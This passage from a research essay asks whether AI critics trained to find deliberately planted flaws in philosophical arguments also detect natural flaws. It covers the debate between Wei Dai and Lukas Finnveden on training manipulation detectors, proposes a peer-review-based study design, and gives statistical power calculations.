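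- Voorhoeve accepts that losing good years can make death bad, and adds a premise about when a life is complete. Someone who has reached the greatest pleasure, which for Epicurus is freedom from pain and distress, would not have a better life by living longer. The argument then works, but only for people who have reached that state.

The flaw in the original could therefore be an invalid inference, a false premise or a missing premise, depending on how the reader fills out the argument. Johansson also finds two different arguments in the passage.

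Supporters of planting flaws can reply that a critic doesn't have to settle a dispute to be useful. Cooper and colleagues hold that people can judge an objection more easily than the conclusion it bears on, although their experts sometimes gave the same critique very different marks. A researcher could record every diagnosis that specialists take seriously and credit a critic for raising any of them, such as any of the three physicalist objections to Jackson's argument.

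Some of these objections also draw on skills that planted flaws can teach. Feldman objects that "bad" means "bad in itself" in the premises and "bad in any way" in the conclusion, and a critic trained on planted shifts of meaning has practised looking for this. Planted flaws offer much less practice at judging whether a loss can harm someone who is unable to experience it, which depends on weighing cases such as the secret betrayal. So the second premise seems true of many errors of inference but false of many disputes about what to assume.

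### Errors that the planter cannot recognise

People and language models can deliberately plant only errors that they recognise as errors, and they may treat a mistake they share as good reasoning. Ebadian and colleagues warn that the models that wrote and checked their items may misjudge how serious a flaw is, and that these errors could shape the benchmark.

Planters can reduce this problem by taking mistakes that philosophers have already identified and putting them into new arguments on other subjects. One alleged mistake is to treat new knowledge as knowledge of a new fact. A planter could write that an absent-minded historian knew every fact about the calendar, that she has just learned that today is the fourth of July, and that there was therefore a fact about the calendar she did not know. Many philosophers, though not all, would call this a mistake.

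People can plant only the kinds of error that philosophers have already recognised, so the range grows as philosophers find new ones. A critic might still find an unrecognised kind of error if planted flaws had taught it something general, such as checking whether a conclusion goes beyond its premises. But a benchmark would give it no credit until an expert agreed. Tests on natural flaws have the same limitation, which is a reason for caution about their scores too.

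### Flaws that have already persuaded someone

The author and usually several readers have already missed any natural flaw that remains in a published argument, but newly planted flaws haven't been filtered this way. Suppose an author's first drafts contain 100 obvious slips and 100 subtle errors, and the author and referees remove 90 of the slips and 20 of the subtle errors, leaving 10 slips and 80 subtle errors in the published versions. A critic that finds 90% of slips and 30% of subtle errors would find 60% of the flaws in the drafts but only 37% of those in the published versions.

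One reply is that people will also want critics for drafts, where careless slips are still common. Another is that researchers can choose persuasive flaws, for example by showing readers the altered arguments and keeping only the flaws that most readers accept.

Cooper and colleagues did something similar when they collected critiques. They had models write many critiques and had their best model judges rate them. They then added the critiques on which the judges disagreed most, along with some that the judges had rated highly, including some that did not deserve it. The overrated critiques contained bad reasoning that nobody had planted and that had already fooled a strong judge.

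The drawback is that experts have to judge each item, since a "flaw" may be persuasive because it is correct. The fourth premise is probably false of ordinary planted flaws when the critic will review published work. Researchers could make it closer to true only by using more expert time on each flaw.

### The exchange between Wei Dai and Lukas Finnveden

The fifth premise came up on the forum LessWrong. Davidson (2023), in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, proposed training one AI system to persuade people of both true and false statements, in cases where researchers know the truth. A second system would work out which tricks the first had used, and a third would learn to recognise them. The third would be a kind of critic trained on deliberately bad arguments.

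Wei Dai, who had written about the nature of philosophical reasoning, asked in a comment whether this would work for philosophy. Philosophers have no list of statements they can be very sure are true or false, and no clear understanding of which arguments are good and which are manipulative. Dai concluded that researchers could not train directly on philosophy, and that training on other topics might miss tricks that work only in philosophy.

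Lukas Finnveden, one of the six experts who rated critiques for Cooper and colleagues, replied that the usual way to get AI help with such topics is to have models imitate human reasoning. He saw few ways to do better. One is to find habits of reasoning that work on questions where people can check the results, then apply those habits where they can't. He said people's ability to do philosophy arguably arose this way, because evolution selected for success in the real world and this made humans much better at philosophy than their chimp ancestors.

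Dai thought this could plausibly help, but he also thought it plausible that philosophical reasoning partly involves a distinct kind of thinking. In that case, habits learned from empirical questions would miss something important.

Planted flaws partly answer Dai's first point. A planter can train a critic on philosophical texts without a list of philosophical truths, because the record covers only what the planter made worse. Dai's worry about tricks specific to philosophy remains, because a planter who doesn't recognise a trick can't plant it. Finnveden's point about evolution is good evidence that some transfer happens, but it doesn't show how much. People's skill at philosophy is hard to measure, so nobody knows how well the process worked in humans.

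The evidence from models is mixed. CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs and still found some errors outside code, while small models trained on planted arithmetic errors missed most of the natural ones. Cooper and colleagues suspect that reasoning training on mathematics and code has done little to improve models' judgement of philosophical critiques. The fifth premise is therefore the most uncertain of the five, and the easiest to test.

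### A study that would test the question

The main difficulty is finding natural flaws with reliable labels. The best source may be peer review, when a referee objects to a step in a paper and the author concedes the point and repairs the argument. Researchers who collected such cases, with permission, would have the flawed draft, the objection and the repaired version. Two other experts should confirm that the objection was right, because authors sometimes give in to referees who are wrong. Cases where the experts disagree, like Jackson's, could go into a separate set in which a critic gets credit for any recognised diagnosis.

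Each case would supply texts of three types:

| Text | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The draft passage with the conceded flaw | Measures recall on natural flaws |
| Two copies of the repaired passage, each with a different planted flaw | Measures recall on planted flaws |
| The repaired passage, lightly reworded in the planter's style | Measures false alarms |

The same author wrote the draft and the repaired passage, so the texts match in topic, difficulty and style. This matters because natural collections can also contain clues to the answer. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote are almost always strong, while critiques by models are disproportionately weak, so a judge could do well just by recognising who wrote each critique. The passages should also come from unpublished or very recent papers, so that critics can't repeat memorised objections.

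Every critic would read every text, make at most three complaints about each, and get no hint about whether a flaw is present. A critic who repeated the referee's objection to the repaired passage would clearly be raising a false alarm, but experts would have to judge the other complaints about repaired passages. With 200 cases and 40 critics, there could be up to 24,000 of these. Cooper and colleagues' raters needed 5 to 15 minutes for short texts. At ten minutes per complaint, judging all of them would take 4,000 hours, and judging a random tenth would take 400.

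Researchers should then answer three questions separately:

- **Level agreement.** Does each critic find the same share of natural flaws as of planted ones? For a critic that finds about half of each, 200 natural and 400 planted flaws would measure the difference to within about 8 or 9 percentage points. That is enough to detect a drop from 60% to 40%, but not one from 50% to 45%.
- **Rank agreement.** Do the critics that find more planted flaws also find more natural ones? The answer is a rank correlation.
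- **Training transfer.** Researchers would train one copy of a model on planted flaws in other texts, and another copy for the same time on ratings of critiques of unedited texts. They would then test both on the natural flaws and the repaired passages. If exactly one copy finds the flaw in 30% of the 200 cases, a gain of 10 percentage points would stand out from chance, but a gain of 5 would not.

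Each result should include the critic's false-alarm rate. A trained critic that finds 10 points more natural flaws but also objects to far more of the repaired passages may just have become more likely to object to any passage.

### How many critics and flaws the ranking needs

A rank correlation is useful only if there are enough flaws to score each critic accurately and enough critics to compare. Cooper and colleagues' results for 42 models on 255 arguments give a rough idea of how many flaws are needed. The models' ranking losses had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of about 0.026. The typical margin of error was about 0.021, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.011. Chance therefore accounts for about one-sixth of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) between models.

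The other five-sixths is the reliability of the scores, the share of the variation that comes from real differences between models. Chance variation shrinks in proportion to the number of arguments, N, which gives approximately:

reliability = N ÷ (N + 50)

These figures come from a test of judging critiques, and critics that have to find flaws themselves may differ by more or less than these did. The same formula holds for critics scored by hits and misses if their recall averages around 50% with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

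Unreliable scores make a correlation look weaker than it is:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability on planted flaws × reliability on natural flaws)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.8, so that the better of two critics has the higher planted score about 80% of the time. The table shows the expected measured correlation in a study with 400 planted flaws, and its 95% confidence interval.

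| Natural flaws | Expected correlation | 10 critics | 20 critics | 40 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.53 | −0.19 to 0.88 | 0.09 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.62 | −0.09 to 0.91 | 0.20 to 0.84 | 0.35 to 0.79 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.00 to 0.93 | 0.28 to 0.87 | 0.43 to 0.83 |

With only 10 critics, a study couldn't rule out that their rankings on planted and natural flaws are unrelated, even if it used 200 natural flaws. Doubling the number of critics from 20 to 40 narrows the interval for the correlation between the rankings more than doubling the number of natural flaws does. About 40 critics and 200 natural flaws seem a reasonable minimum. At that size, the low end of the interval is 0.43, which corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.5 after correcting for unreliable scores. The study could therefore rule out a weak link but could not establish a very strong one.

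Forty critics would probably include several models from each of a few developers, and related models tend to share strengths and weaknesses. If the forty gave only as much information as 20 independent critics, the interval would widen to roughly 0.28 to 0.87. Varying the prompts would not help much, since the critics would still use the same models.

A high correlation between skill at planted flaws and skill at natural philosophical flaws could also arise only because newer and larger models do better at almost everything. Cooper and colleagues found that their ranking of models largely matched rankings on general tests. Researchers should therefore rank the critics by a general test with no planted flaws as well. If that ranking predicts skill at natural philosophical flaws just as well, the planted flaws add nothing to what a general test measures.
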